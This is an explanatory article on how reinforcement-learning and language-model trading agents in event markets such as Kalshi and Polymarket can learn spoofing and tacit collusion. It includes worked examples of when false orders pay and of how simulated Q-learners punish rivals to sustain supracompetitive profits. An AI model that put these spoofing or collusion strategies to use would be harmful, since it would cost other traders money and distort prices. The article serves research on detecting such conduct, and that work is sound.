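# Spoofing and tacit collusion by reinforcement-learning trading agents, and what they imply for language-model bots in event markets

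## Event markets, spoofing and tacit collusion explained

A prediction market is an exchange where traders buy and sell contracts on whether something will happen, such as an interest-rate cut, an election result or a home win. Two of the largest are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain. Both publish their prices in machine-readable form, and some of the programs that trade there now let a large language model choose their trades.

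Research on trading programs has concentrated on two behaviours that cost other traders money. In spoofing, a trader places orders it intends to cancel before they are filled, to mislead others about supply or demand. In tacit collusion, competitors hold back from competing with each other without any agreement or communication. In computer simulations, agents that learn by trial and error have learned both behaviours without being instructed to.

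### Event contracts and order books

An event contract pays either a fixed sum, usually $1, or nothing. A Yes contract pays if a stated event happens, and a No contract pays if it doesn't. Exactly one of the two pays, so together they are worth $1, and a Yes price of $0.60 corresponds to a No price of $0.40.

People commonly read a $0.60 price as a 60% chance. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects 70 cents on average from a contract that costs 60, and therefore buys. Such buying raises the price until nobody with money to spend sees a bargain. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) limits this reading to prices "in liquid markets", where there are enough orders to absorb a trade. That condition is harder to take for granted now that exchanges list many more contracts, because listing a contract does not by itself bring traders.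 *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, reports that registered exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025.

Traders buy and sell through an order book, which lists resting offers by price and quantity. Here is an invented order book for a single Yes contract, in a thin version and a deep version with ten times the quantity at every price.

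| Resting order | Price | Contracts, thin book | Contracts, deep book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell Yes | $0.70 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Sell Yes | $0.67 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Sell Yes | $0.64 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Sell Yes | $0.62 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Sell Yes | $0.61 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Buy Yes | $0.59 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Buy Yes | $0.58 | 200 | 2,000 |

Suppose a trader buys 1,000 Yes contracts at the best available prices. In the deep book, the whole order trades at $0.61 and costs $610, and 1,000 contracts remain on sale at that price. In the thin book, the order uses up everything on sale at $0.61, $0.62, $0.64 and $0.67, and the last 100 contracts trade at $0.70. The order costs $646 and raises the lowest selling price by nine cents. If the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is taken as the probability, it rises from 60% to 64.5%, although nothing else has happened. Price impact is how far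 the price moves for each contract bought or sold, and a thin market is one in which a modest order moves the price like this.

According to Kalshi's *Getting Orderbook Data*, the exchange's order book feed contains only bids, because an offer to sell Yes at $0.61 is equivalent to a bid for No at $0.39. A program that reads the feed has to convert the No bids to get the Yes offers.

Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured how thin event markets are, using 600 Polymarket markets between February and April 2026. For contracts priced near the middle of the range, the median gap between the best buying and selling prices (the spread) was 4% of the price, or two cents on a fifty-cent contract. For contracts under ten cents, it was about 18%. The best price level held only about 14% of the quantity in the ten best levels, so an order too large for the best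 price has to fill the rest at worse prices, as the purchase above did. The sample leaves out markets with fewer than 100 trades in four weeks, so these figures exclude the thinnest contracts.

### Spoofing

A trader holds 300 Yes contracts and wants to sell them in the same thin book. Selling them all at once would bring $0.59 each for 250 and $0.58 each for the other 50, or $176.50 in total.

The trader instead posts a genuine offer to sell 300 contracts at $0.63, then adds a bid for 3,000 at $0.58, one cent below the best bid. The book fills the best price first and, at the same price, the oldest order first, so the 250 contracts bid at $0.59 and the 200 already bid at $0.58 would fill before the trader's bid. The book now shows bids for 3,450 contracts against 1,600 on sale, up from 450 against 1,600 before the large bid. Other traders, or programs that forecast the next price move from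 the balance of the book, predict a rise and buy. They take the 350 contracts on sale at $0.61 and $0.62, then the trader's 300 at $0.63. The trader collects $189 and cancels the large bid. The price drifts back, and the buyers have overpaid.

The false bid is risky because, if other traders sell more than 450 contracts while it stands, the spoofer ends up buying more of the contracts it was trying to sell. In the deep book, the same bid for 3,000 would probably have persuaded nobody, because it would have raised the buying side from 4,500 contracts to 7,500, still well short of the roughly 13,000 on sale.

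Cancelling orders is ordinary. A market maker, a trader who keeps both buy and sell orders in the book and earns the gap between them, has to withdraw its quotes when news makes them stale. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, points out that a high ratio of cancellations to trades can come from professional quoting, an exchange's own rules or an eventful day. Spoofing differs from ordinary cancelling in the trader's purpose when placing the order. In guidance of May 2013, the CFTC took the view that spoofing requires an intent to cancel before execution. Cancelling the rest of a partly filled order in good faith is therefore not spoofing, but a partial fill does not rule spoofing out, and a single instance can be enough to count as spoofing.

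Intent is hard to establish when the trader is a program that learned by trial and error, because it leaves no written record of its reasons. A workable substitute is to ask whether the order would have been worth placing if no other trader had reacted to it. The bid for 3,000 contracts fails that test because its owner was selling, and the bid was useful only for changing what others believed.

### Tacit collusion

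The textbook case has two sellers with identical products and costs. Competition pushes the price down to cost, and neither makes a profit. Suppose both charge more and make a combined profit of $100 a day, split equally. One could undercut the other by a cent and take nearly the whole $100 today. If the rival responds by selling at cost from tomorrow on, the seller that undercut makes no profit after today.

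Whether cheating pays depends on how much the sellers value future profits. Economists measure this with a discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. Sticking to the high price is worth 50 × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 50/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 100. The two are equal at δ = ½, and above that value the high price holds without outside enforcement. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive this threshold and extend it to *n* sellers, where it becomes 1 − 1/*n*. Three sellers need a δ of at least two-thirds and ten need 0.9, because with more sellers each has a smaller share to protect and a larger share to take from the others.

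The rival here follows a trigger strategy, cooperating until somebody appears to cheat and then competing hard. The hard competition can be temporary or, as in this example, permanent. Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for such a strategy to work. The retaliation must cost the cheat enough to deter cheating, and the retaliator must find it worthwhile to carry out when the time comes. Neither condition requires the sellers to communicate.

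In an event market, market makers can collude in the same way as sellers. Two of them might both buy at $0.55 and sell at $0.65 when competition would have brought those prices to $0.59 and $0.61, so everyone who buys from them pays four cents more per contract. One could cheat by offering to sell at $0.64, and the other could retaliate by narrowing its quotes for long enough to leave the cheat worse off than if it had kept to $0.65.

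Wide quotes or high prices do not prove any of this, however. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) gives the example of firms that persuade a government to impose a price floor, which raises prices above the competitive level without collusion. He defines collusion by the strategies behind the price, which must reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for leaving. Dubach, for example, found wide spreads on long shots and suspects that market makers demand them as compensation for the risk of holding such contracts. His data cannot settle this, and a cartel of market makers could produce the same spreads.

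Researchers usually place an outcome on a scale between two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the Nash outcome, in which no trader gains by changing only its own behaviour. The cartel benchmark is the outcome that maximises the traders' joint profit. Profit above the competitive benchmark is called supracompetitive. An outcome's position on this scale does not show what caused it.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, consider two sellers who both charge 1.81. They ask whether, if one cuts to 1.63, the other follows and the cut ends up losing money. Past prices may not contain the answer, because nobody cuts in a stable market. Prices that move together are also weak evidence of punishment. In the pricing game they study, a seller who considers only today's profit already lowers its price by roughly 30 to 45 cents for each dollar a rival cuts. They propose a forced-deviation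 test, which copies the running market, makes one agent cheat in the copy, and compares how its rival responds.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the results and comes to favour the actions that have brought higher rewards. Most simulations of collusion use Q-learning, an early, simple form that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation and updates the estimates as it learns.

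Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use the standard set-up for two sellers. Each can choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, which makes 225 rows. The seller mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes, less and less often as training goes on, a random one. After each period it revises a single entry:

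new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action taken, α the learning rate (0.15 in this set-up) and δ the discount factor (0.95). The bracket estimates the action's value from the latest experience, as the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the situation that followed. The learning rate sets how far this new estimate moves the old one.

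Suppose both sellers are charging 1.81 and one of them tries 1.63 at random. In this game's demand model, the cut earns about 0.37 that period, against 0.33 for staying put. Suppose also that the old estimate for the cut was 6.00 and that the best entry in the next row, where the seller has just undercut its rival, is 5.60. The bracket comes to 0.37 + 0.95 × 5.60 = 5.69, and the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 5.69 = 5.95. The cut earned more that period, but its estimate fell because earlier visits to that row had gone badly, perhaps because the rival tended to answer low prices with low prices. If the best entry in the next row had been 6.56, which is what earning 0.33 every period forever is worth, the estimate would have risen to 6.09.

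Nothing in the table represents a rival, a cartel or a threat. If the agent avoids undercutting, it does so because of numbers accumulated in this way, which can be wrong. An entry changes only when the agent visits it, so a few unlucky early trials can make the agent avoid a good action for a very long time. Learning is also slow. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair of sellers for two million periods, which at one decision per second would take about 23 days, longer than many event contracts exist.

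### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads market information and makes trading decisions. It can trade from a prompt alone, with no training in the market. Tran and Yu gave their prompted traders a plain-language description of the market, the goal of maximising total profit, the last 30 periods of play and a note the model had written to itself. The prompt never mentioned competition, collusion or punishment. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout the session, so anything it learns is kept only in the text it is given.

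The alternative is to train the model further by reinforcement learning. Tran and Yu did this with small open models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their procedure runs a group of sessions, credits each action with the profit that followed it, and adjusts the parameters so that actions with above-average credit become more likely. The model can train against a scripted program or, in self-play, a copy of itself. If an action gets credit only for the profit of its own period, the model cannot learn that a price cut today brings a price war tomorrow.

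The smallest of their models, when prompted but not yet trained, priced far above what a monopolist would charge, earned about an eighth of the competitive profit and ignored its rival. Judged by price alone, it would have looked like an extreme cartel. Fifty rounds of self-play brought its price close to the competitive level, but it still ignored its rival. A model of that size is a poor stand-in for the commercial ones that people connect to trading accounts, so these numbers should not be applied to them.

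A Q-learner starts with an empty or arbitrary table and learns everything by trial and error. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text, presumably including accounts of price wars and spoofing cases, so it doesn't need two million periods of practice before it can do something similar. Several bots running on the same model may also read the same headline and place nearly the same order, which can look like coordination from the outside.

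Harrington accepted that learning programs can reach prices above the competitive level in very simplified settings, but left open how easily this would happen in markets as complex as real ones. Event contracts differ greatly from those settings. The simulated market typically has two agents, constant demand and no closing date. Every event contract stops trading once its event has resolved, and liquidity in the median market of Dubach's sample was spread as widely as if 32 equal market makers had supplied it, although a few markets depended on one to three accounts. It is unclear whether results from small simulated markets hold when many language-model bots trade the same event contracts.

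## Theory: when joint restraint and false orders pay

A trader who knows more than the market about an event can make only a limited profit from that knowledge, because each contract they buy raises the price. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gave the standard model of this limit, and researchers still use versions of it to test learning programs. Researchers can also use the model to calculate how much several informed traders could gain by all buying less, and how much one of them could gain by buying more while the others hold back.

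### The Kyle market

Kyle's market has three kinds of participants. An insider knows what the asset will turn out to be worth. Uninformed traders place random orders that have nothing to do with that value. Market makers take the other side of every order, but they see only the total and cannot tell how much of it came from the insider. They set the price at the value they expect given that total, so on average they neither gain nor lose. If values and uninformed orders follow a bell curve, the price moves in proportion to the total:

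price = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here p₀ is the starting price, x the insider's order, u the uninformed orders and λ the price impact. A market with a small λ is deep. If the true value is v, the insider expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. That profit is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which is half the order that would push the price to v.

The price impact, λ, depends on how much uninformed trading there is to hide the insider's order. In Kyle's solution, λ is half the standard deviation of the value divided by the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. If uninformed trading doubles, the insider doubles its order and its profit, and prices behave as before. That profit comes from the uninformed traders, since the market makers break even. The same private information therefore earns less in a thin market with few uninformed traders, and informed bots there have less profit to share, whether they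 compete or not.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put several informed traders into this market and repeat it with a new short-lived asset each round. They compare the asset to derivatives about to expire. An event contract that opens and closes on the same day is similar.

### What a cartel gains

The following example is invented, and its figures come from Kyle's price rule with the price impact held fixed. Because that rule is linear, it can only approximate the price of an event contract, which has to stay between $0 and $1.

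A Yes contract trades at 50 cents, and several bots know that the event has a 70% chance of happening. Each contract bought raises the price by 0.01 cent, all orders in a round trade at the same final price, and uninformed orders average zero. If the bots buy X contracts in total, the price rises to 50 + 0.01X cents and they earn 20 − 0.01X cents per contract. Their joint profit is largest at 1,000 contracts, when the price reaches 60 cents and they make $100. This is the cartel benchmark.

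Two bots would reach that outcome by buying 500 contracts each, but each has a reason to buy more. One extra contract earns its buyer 10 cents. It also raises the price of the buyer's other 500 contracts by 0.01 cent each, which costs 5 cents. The rival loses another 5 cents on its own 500, but the buyer ignores that loss. Both bots keep buying until an extra contract would no longer add to their own profit, which happens at 667 contracts each. The price is then 63.3 cents and joint profit falls to $88.89, which is the competitive benchmark for two bots. In general, each of I competing bots buys 2,000/(I + 1) contracts. Ten bots buy 182 each, which raises the price to 68.2 cents and reduces joint profit to $33.06.

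Joint restraint raises profit by 12.5% for two bots and roughly triples it for ten. It also makes the price a worse forecast. The price, read as a probability, is 10 points too low under the cartel and less than two points too low when ten bots compete.

Assuming a fixed price impact overstates the cartel's gains. Tran and Yu point out that a cartel facing a fixed price rule gains at the market maker's expense. Market makers who noticed the restraint would move the price further for each contract, because each contract would then reflect a larger gap in value. With that adjustment, Tran and Yu's benchmark orders imply that ten bots gain about 74% from a cartel instead of 200%, and two bots gain about 6%.

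A collusion index turns an outcome's position between the two benchmarks into a number:

index = (competitive total − actual total) / (competitive total − cartel total)

The score is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the cartel benchmark. Ten bots that buy 1,409 contracts in total, halfway between the competitive total of 1,818 and the cartel total of 1,000, score 0.5. Dou and colleagues calculate the score from profits instead of orders. The same ten bots would score 0.75 on that version, because joint profit changes little near its peak. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same version.

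The index can also mislead when agents trade by habit. Suppose two bots always buy 500 contracts each, whatever the market. With an impact of 0.01 cent, they score exactly 1. If the impact doubles, they score −2, because 1,000 contracts is then more than even competitors would buy. If it halves, they score 2.5. Tran and Yu prove more generally that a rule that ignores market depth can produce a score matching any degree of competition or collusion.

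### How patient the cartel must be

Ten bots in the cartel are each supposed to buy 100 contracts and earn $10 a round. If nine do so, the tenth does best by buying 550. The price then rises to 64.5 cents, and the cheat earns $30.25 while each of the others earns $5.50. If all ten detect this and compete in every later round, each earns $3.31 a round.

The calculation for any number of bots uses one common factor, K = (v − p₀)²/λ, which is $400 in the example. In each round a bot earns K/4I in the cartel, K/(I + 1)² in competition, and K(I + 1)²/16I² if it alone cheats. With δ again the value today of a dollar that arrives next round, the cartel holds if

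cartel share/(1 − δ) ≥ cheating profit + δ × competitive profit/(1 − δ)

Rearranged, δ has to be at least (cheating profit − cartel share)/(cheating profit − competitive profit). K cancels out, and what remains is

δ ≥ (I + 1)² / ((I + 1)² + 4I)

| Informed bots | Price if they compete | Joint profit if they compete | Cartel share per bot | One round of cheating | Lowest δ that holds the cartel |
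|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.3¢ | $88.89 | $50.00 | $56.25 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 68.2¢ | $33.06 | $10.00 | $30.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 69.6¢ | $7.69 | $2.00 | $26.01 | 0.93 |

Tran and Yu calculate the same threshold for two traders, and 0.571 for three. Price impact drops out of the calculation, so bots need no more patience in a thin market than in a deep one. The threshold rises with the number of bots, though less than it does for sellers of identical products, where ten sellers need a δ of 0.9. A bot that cheats in a group of ten only triples its income, and competition still leaves each bot a third of its share of the cartel's profit.

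Anyone outside the arrangement weakens it. An eleventh informed bot that is not part of the cartel would buy 500 contracts on top of the cartel's 1,000, earn $25, and cut the cartel's profit to $50. The cartel's members could not punish that bot without giving up the cartel.

### Punishment through noisy prices

The calculation above assumes that everyone sees who cheated. In an anonymous market a bot sees only the price and its own orders, so it may not be able to tell whether cheating or uninformed buying raised the price. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how a cartel could survive this. The firms in its model choose how much to produce, cannot see each other's output, and sell at a price that also depends on random demand. They settle on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all produce at the competitive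 level for a fixed number of periods and then return to restraint. For informed buyers the trigger is reversed, and they return to competition when the price rises too high.

In this scheme no firm cheats, but a price war still starts whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that weak demand caused the low price, and they still fight because the trigger would deter no one if they ignored it. No firm gains by leaving the war early, since competing is its best response while the others compete. Green and Porter concluded that sharp, temporary price falls can be part of a stable cartel, although observers had usually taken them as signs that a cartel was breaking down.

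They illustrate the scheme with an invented industry in which a false alarm has a 2.5% chance each week and a war lasts ten weeks, which gives about one war a year. These figures are close to estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. Applied to the ten bots, with a δ of 0.95, they show how noise lets small amounts of cheating through. If uninformed orders have a standard deviation of 100 contracts, which moves the price by one cent, a 2.5% false-alarm rate puts the trigger at about 62 cents, and each war costs each bot about $43 in today's money.

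A bot that buys 550 contracts gains an extra $20.25 but almost certainly starts a war, so it loses by cheating. A bot that buys 150 earns $14.25 instead of $10. This raises the chance of a war from 2.5% to about 7%, which costs the bot about $2 on average, so it still comes out ahead. Every other bot has the same incentive, so the cartel has to accept less restraint, longer wars or more false alarms. Green and Porter likewise found that the output with the highest joint profit may be impossible to sustain.

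Cartel members have particular trouble policing each other in Kyle's market, because the uninformed orders that hide informed traders from the market maker also hide a cheat from its partners. Tran and Yu calculate that, with fixed price impact and an asset value one standard deviation from its average, a cheat in a two-trader cartel shifts total orders by only 0.27 standard deviations of the uninformed orders. Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers cannot sustain collusion when uninformed trading is heavy or when the market maker cares mainly about setting an accurate price. In the second case, informed traders have to trade cautiously to protect their information, so their orders affect the price too little for partners to monitor. Collusion through price triggers is possible only when there is little uninformed trading and enough investors buy simply because the price is below its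 usual level, without trying to learn from it. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, some learning agents earned supracompetitive profits outside these conditions, but without any punishment.

Green and Porter also assumed a stable industry in which everything was public except each firm's own output. They thought their scheme could arise without an agreement, but was so complicated that it was natural to assume an explicit one. The laboratory test *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* found that monitoring is a key factor in collusion. Permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than the temporary ones in Green and Porter's theory.

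### A known end date

The threat of a permanent price war cannot sustain collusion if the bots know which round is the last. Suppose ten bots know that they will trade together for exactly 20 rounds. In round 20 they all compete, because no later round remains in which to punish cheating. Since they will compete in round 20 whatever happens, they also have nothing to lose by cheating in round 19, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. The cartel fails from the start, however much the bots value future profits, because each round on its own has only one equilibrium, the competitive one.

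Joint restraint can last when the bots don't know which round will be the last. If every round has a 10% chance of being the last, a dollar next round is worth at most 90 cents today, so δ includes the chance of another round. Ten bots would need at least a 75% chance of another round to sustain joint restraint, which means at least four rounds on average. The threat of retaliation is much weaker in a contract on an election with a fixed date than in one on whether a minister will resign, which could resolve any day. A daily series of contracts can also keep retaliation possible if the same bots return each day. Dou and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which a new asset arrives every round forever.

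Rounds of trading in the same contract are not separate games, because buying in one round raises the price at which the next one starts. In Kyle's model, an insider who trades many times in one day spreads out its orders, and the price reflects all of its information by the close. If a cartel kept the price at 60 cents, anyone else who worked out the true chance could buy the contract for ten cents less than it was worth.

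This backward reasoning also assumes that agents know the closing date and reason from it. A Q-learner whose table records only past prices does not track the time left, so it cannot compete harder as the close approaches. A language-model agent can read the closing date in the contract's description.

### When a false order pays

A false order makes or loses money within minutes, so neither patience nor a partner is necessary. Suppose a trader holds H contracts that it wants to sell and posts a false bid for Q more. The bid raises the price at which it sells by Δ per contract. With probability f somebody fills the bid before the trader cancels it, and the trader then loses ℓ on each contract it has bought. On average the bid pays if

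HΔ > fQℓ + fees

With 1,000 contracts and a price response of 3 cents, the gain is $30. If the false bid is for 5,000 contracts, has a 10% chance of being filled and would lose 4 cents a contract, the expected loss is 10% × 5,000 × 4 cents, or $20. The trader's expected profit is therefore $10 before fees. It falls to zero if the chance of being filled rises to 15% or the price response drops to 2 cents.

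*On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) derives the same trade-off for a buyer. In its simplest case, the buyer wants two shares, and the price is about to move up or down by one unit. A false offer to sell one share lowers the chance of a rise from p̄ to p, and an incoming buyer takes it with probability q. Waiting costs 19 + 4p̄ on average without the false offer and 19 + 4p + q with it, so the offer pays if 4(p̄ − p) > q. If the false offer cuts the chance of a rise from 50% to 40%, it pays as long as its chance of being filled is below 40%.

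Their full model also accounts for the shape of the order book. False orders pay more readily when buying and selling interest are nearly equal, when the trader's real order is large relative to the book, and when the false order sits some way behind the best price, where it is less likely to fill. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a neural network on bitcoin and ether trading at Coinbase to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order, given the order's size and distance from the best price. A model that ignored distance fit the data badly. They then calculated a spoofer's expected gain from every order submitted over four days, and found that 31% of the large orders could have spoofed the market. These orders may have been genuine, since genuine orders can affect the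 price in the same way.

The theory doesn't settle whether thin markets are easier to spoof. A modest false order moves the price further in a thin book, but the trader can sell fewer contracts at the better price. In the earlier thin-book example, the spoofer gained only $12.50 on its 300 contracts. If its bid for 3,000 contracts would have lost 4 cents a contract when filled, being filled about one time in ten would have erased that gain. Tao and colleagues found their results on market depth inconclusive, but they cite Lee and colleagues, who found that spoofers on the Korean exchange preferred smaller and more volatile stocks.

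Spoofing event contracts carries an extra risk because news can settle the question at once. Suppose the false bid is for 5,000 Yes contracts at 58 cents, and there is a 1% chance that the event is ruled out before the trader cancels. Holders of Yes contracts would then rush to sell into the bid, and the trader would lose 58 cents on each contract. This risk alone would cost $29 on average, almost the whole $30 gain.

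If other traders ignore resting orders, Δ is zero, so the left side of the condition is zero and a false order can only lose money. Tao and colleagues assume that the whole market responds to the balance of the book and that nobody allows for a spoofer. Kyle's market makers, by contrast, take the insider's strategy into account when they set prices. Traders who allowed for spoofing in the same way would discount large bids that tend to be cancelled, and Δ would shrink as spoofing became more common.

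## Simulations: Q-learning agents that coordinate without communicating

The theory of joint restraint assumes that traders understand the game they are playing. A Q-learning agent has no concept of a rival or a threat, so only experiments can show whether such agents still hold back. Researchers ran these experiments first with agents acting as sellers who set prices, and later with agents acting as informed traders.

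### Two sellers that learn to set prices

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learners set prices for similar products. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later used the same set-up, with 15 possible prices. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Two competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each per period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each. The 15 prices run from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92.

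Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and speed at which experimentation fades. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any row of its Q-table for 100,000 periods. Sessions lasted about 850,000 periods on average. Across the combinations, average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With typical settings, they were 85% of the way, at roughly 0.32 per seller per period. The sellers exchanged no messages, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

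To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues also forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, then let both sellers follow their tables again. The rival cut its price too. Both then raised their prices step by step and were back near the old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that had been forced to cut its price lost money overall.

In the earlier example, with prices of 1.81 and 1.63, one period of retaliation is enough to make a price cut unprofitable. When both sellers charge 1.81, each earns 0.328 a period. A seller that cuts to 1.63 earns 0.367, a gain of 0.039. If the rival also charges 1.63 in the next period, both earn 0.283, so the seller that cut its price loses 0.045, or 0.043 after discounting, which is more than it gained. The price wars in the simulations lasted longer than one period.

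Three sellers got 64% of the way to the monopoly profit, and four got 56%. Theory predicts a decline because a larger group needs more patience to hold a high price. Learning also becomes harder, because the table grows from 225 rows with two sellers to 3,375 with three and 50,625 with four, and each agent has to visit a row many times before its estimates there are reliable.

Sellers in this market see each other's prices exactly. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021), the same four economists put Q-learners into a market adapted from Green and Porter's, in which each firm sees only a market price that also depends on random demand. Given enough time, the agents still learned to restrict output. Low prices set off price wars, whether the cause was cheating or a random drop in demand. These price wars were harshest at the start and then faded.

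### Retaliation or incomplete learning

A seller may keep its price high because undercutting has led to price wars, or because it never learned that undercutting pays. Its profits can look the same in both cases.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, traced high prices to the way Q-learning updates its table. Unlike an ordinary learner, a synchronous learner updates the entries for every price at once, using the profit each would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the example above, a synchronous seller charging 1.81 would update the entry for 1.63 with a profit of 0.367 in every period, even if it had never charged that price. Ordinary learners ended up with prices well above the competitive level, and synchronous learners with prices close to it.

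A seller that learns synchronously has to know the demand curve, and Dou and colleagues point out that a learner relying on a model of its market does badly if the model is wrong. A bot on an event exchange is better placed than most sellers because the public order book shows it what a larger order would have cost, although not how other traders would have reacted.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the same kind of Q-learner works in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), a working paper that led to a 2026 article in *Management Science*. They saw no immediate reason for alarm, and set out what evidence would show that a pricing program threatens competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Deng, Schiffer and Bichler compared table-based Q-learning with programs that store what they learn in a neural network. The table-based programs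 set more collusive prices than the neural networks did, though the result also depended on the market. Among the network methods, proximal policy optimisation was the least prone to high prices. A literature review, PYMNTS's *Algorithmic Collusion or Algorithmic Confusion*, likewise found that high prices often come from limitations in an algorithm's design, and that more sophisticated programs often compete harder.

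Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023). They accepted that learning programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible, and called such cases spurious. In their analysis, whether a program learns spurious or genuine collusion depends on how much it experiments and how.

With that concession, the forced price cuts of 2020 are still evidence of retaliation, but only for the sellers that Calvano and colleagues tested. Other learners and markets need their own tests, and Tran and Yu ran one on Q-learners in 2026.

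### A trading game for learning agents

Restraint is harder to enforce among informed traders than among sellers. Dou and colleagues tested whether Q-learners show restraint anyway in an extended version of the Kyle market. In July 2025 their study was a working paper that they were revising for the *American Economic Review*.

Each round of the game runs as follows.

1. The simulation draws the asset's value from ten equally likely levels around an average of 1, with a standard deviation close to 1. Every informed agent sees the value.
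2. Each agent submits an order, and uninformed traders submit a random one.
3. The market maker sees only the total. It sets a price that keeps its own inventory small and, with a much lower weight, keeps the price close to the value. It estimates how to do this from the last 10,000 rounds.
4. Information-insensitive investors, who look only at the price, buy if it is below 1 and sell if it is above.
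5. The asset pays its value. An agent's profit is its order multiplied by the difference between value and price. The next round brings a new asset.

In the main version, the information-insensitive investors buy 500 more units each time the price falls by 1. They absorb most of what the agents trade, and an extra one-unit order moves the price by about 0.002.

Each agent's table has 3,100 rows, one for every combination of the last price (31 levels), the last value (ten levels) and the current value (ten levels). The agent chooses among 15 order sizes, so it has 46,500 entries to learn. The table includes the last value because a last price of 1.5 is normal if the asset was worth 2 and suspicious if it was worth 1.6.

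The 15 order sizes run from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one. In the earlier example, where two bots know that a 50-cent contract is worth 70 cents, the cartel order is 500 contracts each and the competitive order is 667, so the grid would run from 483 to 683 in steps of about 14. An agent cannot stay out of the market or flood it, which limits how far results can fall outside the two benchmarks.

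Agents start by placing random orders and slowly shift to the order with the highest estimate. On average, an agent tries each order size at random about 1.3 million times before it stops experimenting, or about 133,000 times for each value of the asset. The learning rate is 0.01 and the discount factor 0.95. Each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions, and a session ends only when no agent's strategy has changed for a million rounds in a row. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, or about eight months to 1,600 years at one round per second.

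No event contract lasts that long. Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms train their programs in simulated markets first, as developers of self-driving cars do. This deals with the problem of time, but each agent in the simulation learns alongside the rival it will go on facing. In a real market, a bot that learned restraint with one partner may meet a rival that learned something else.

### Price triggers when uninformed trading is low

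With two agents and uninformed orders that had a standard deviation of 0.1, the agents scored about 0.75 on the profit version of the collusion index. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, compared with a maximum of 12.5% for a cartel of two. By the end of nearly all sessions, the agents punished aggressive trading.

Dou and colleagues explain how the agents come to coordinate. In the example with the 50-cent contract, a rival that picks at random buys 583 contracts on average. The most profitable reply is 708, more than the grid allows, so while both agents still trade at random, each agent's table gives its highest values to the largest orders.

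As the agents experiment less, they both act on these estimates and buy heavily. When each buys 683 contracts, the price rises to 63.7 cents and each earns about $43, compared with $50 if both had bought 500. The estimates for large orders therefore fall, whatever the last price was.

Some rows of the table record a last price that moved only part of the way towards the last value, which happens when both agents held back. In those rows, the estimates for large orders eventually fall below those for small ones. Once both agents buy less there, they earn more. The resulting moderate price puts them in the same kind of row next time, and each repetition raises the estimates for small orders.

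Other rows record a price that moved strongly towards the value. In those rows the rival still trades heavily and the best reply is to do the same, so the agent competes. This looks like punishment for cheating, although the table contains only separate estimates for each row. Dou and colleagues offer this account as an intuition, because no general theorem covers learning agents in a market this complex.

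They tested it on markets that had finished training. In one test they added an unexpected uninformed order, which pushed the price further than usual and cost the agents money. When this order was 0.25% of an agent's usual order, the agents did not react on average. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts in all three cases, and slightly more aggressively than usual in the round after that. A price trigger produces this pattern, with no reaction below some threshold and a roughly constant reaction above it. As in Green and Porter's scheme, the agents traded aggressively even though neither had cheated.

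In another test, Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more for a single round. It earned more in that round and its rival earned less. In the next round both traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual.

The most convincing test removed the last price from the agents' Q-tables, so they could no longer condition their orders on it or monitor each other. They then competed, and the collusion index fell to zero. Because the learners and the grid of orders were unchanged, neither the grid nor slow learning can explain the collusion at low levels of uninformed trading.

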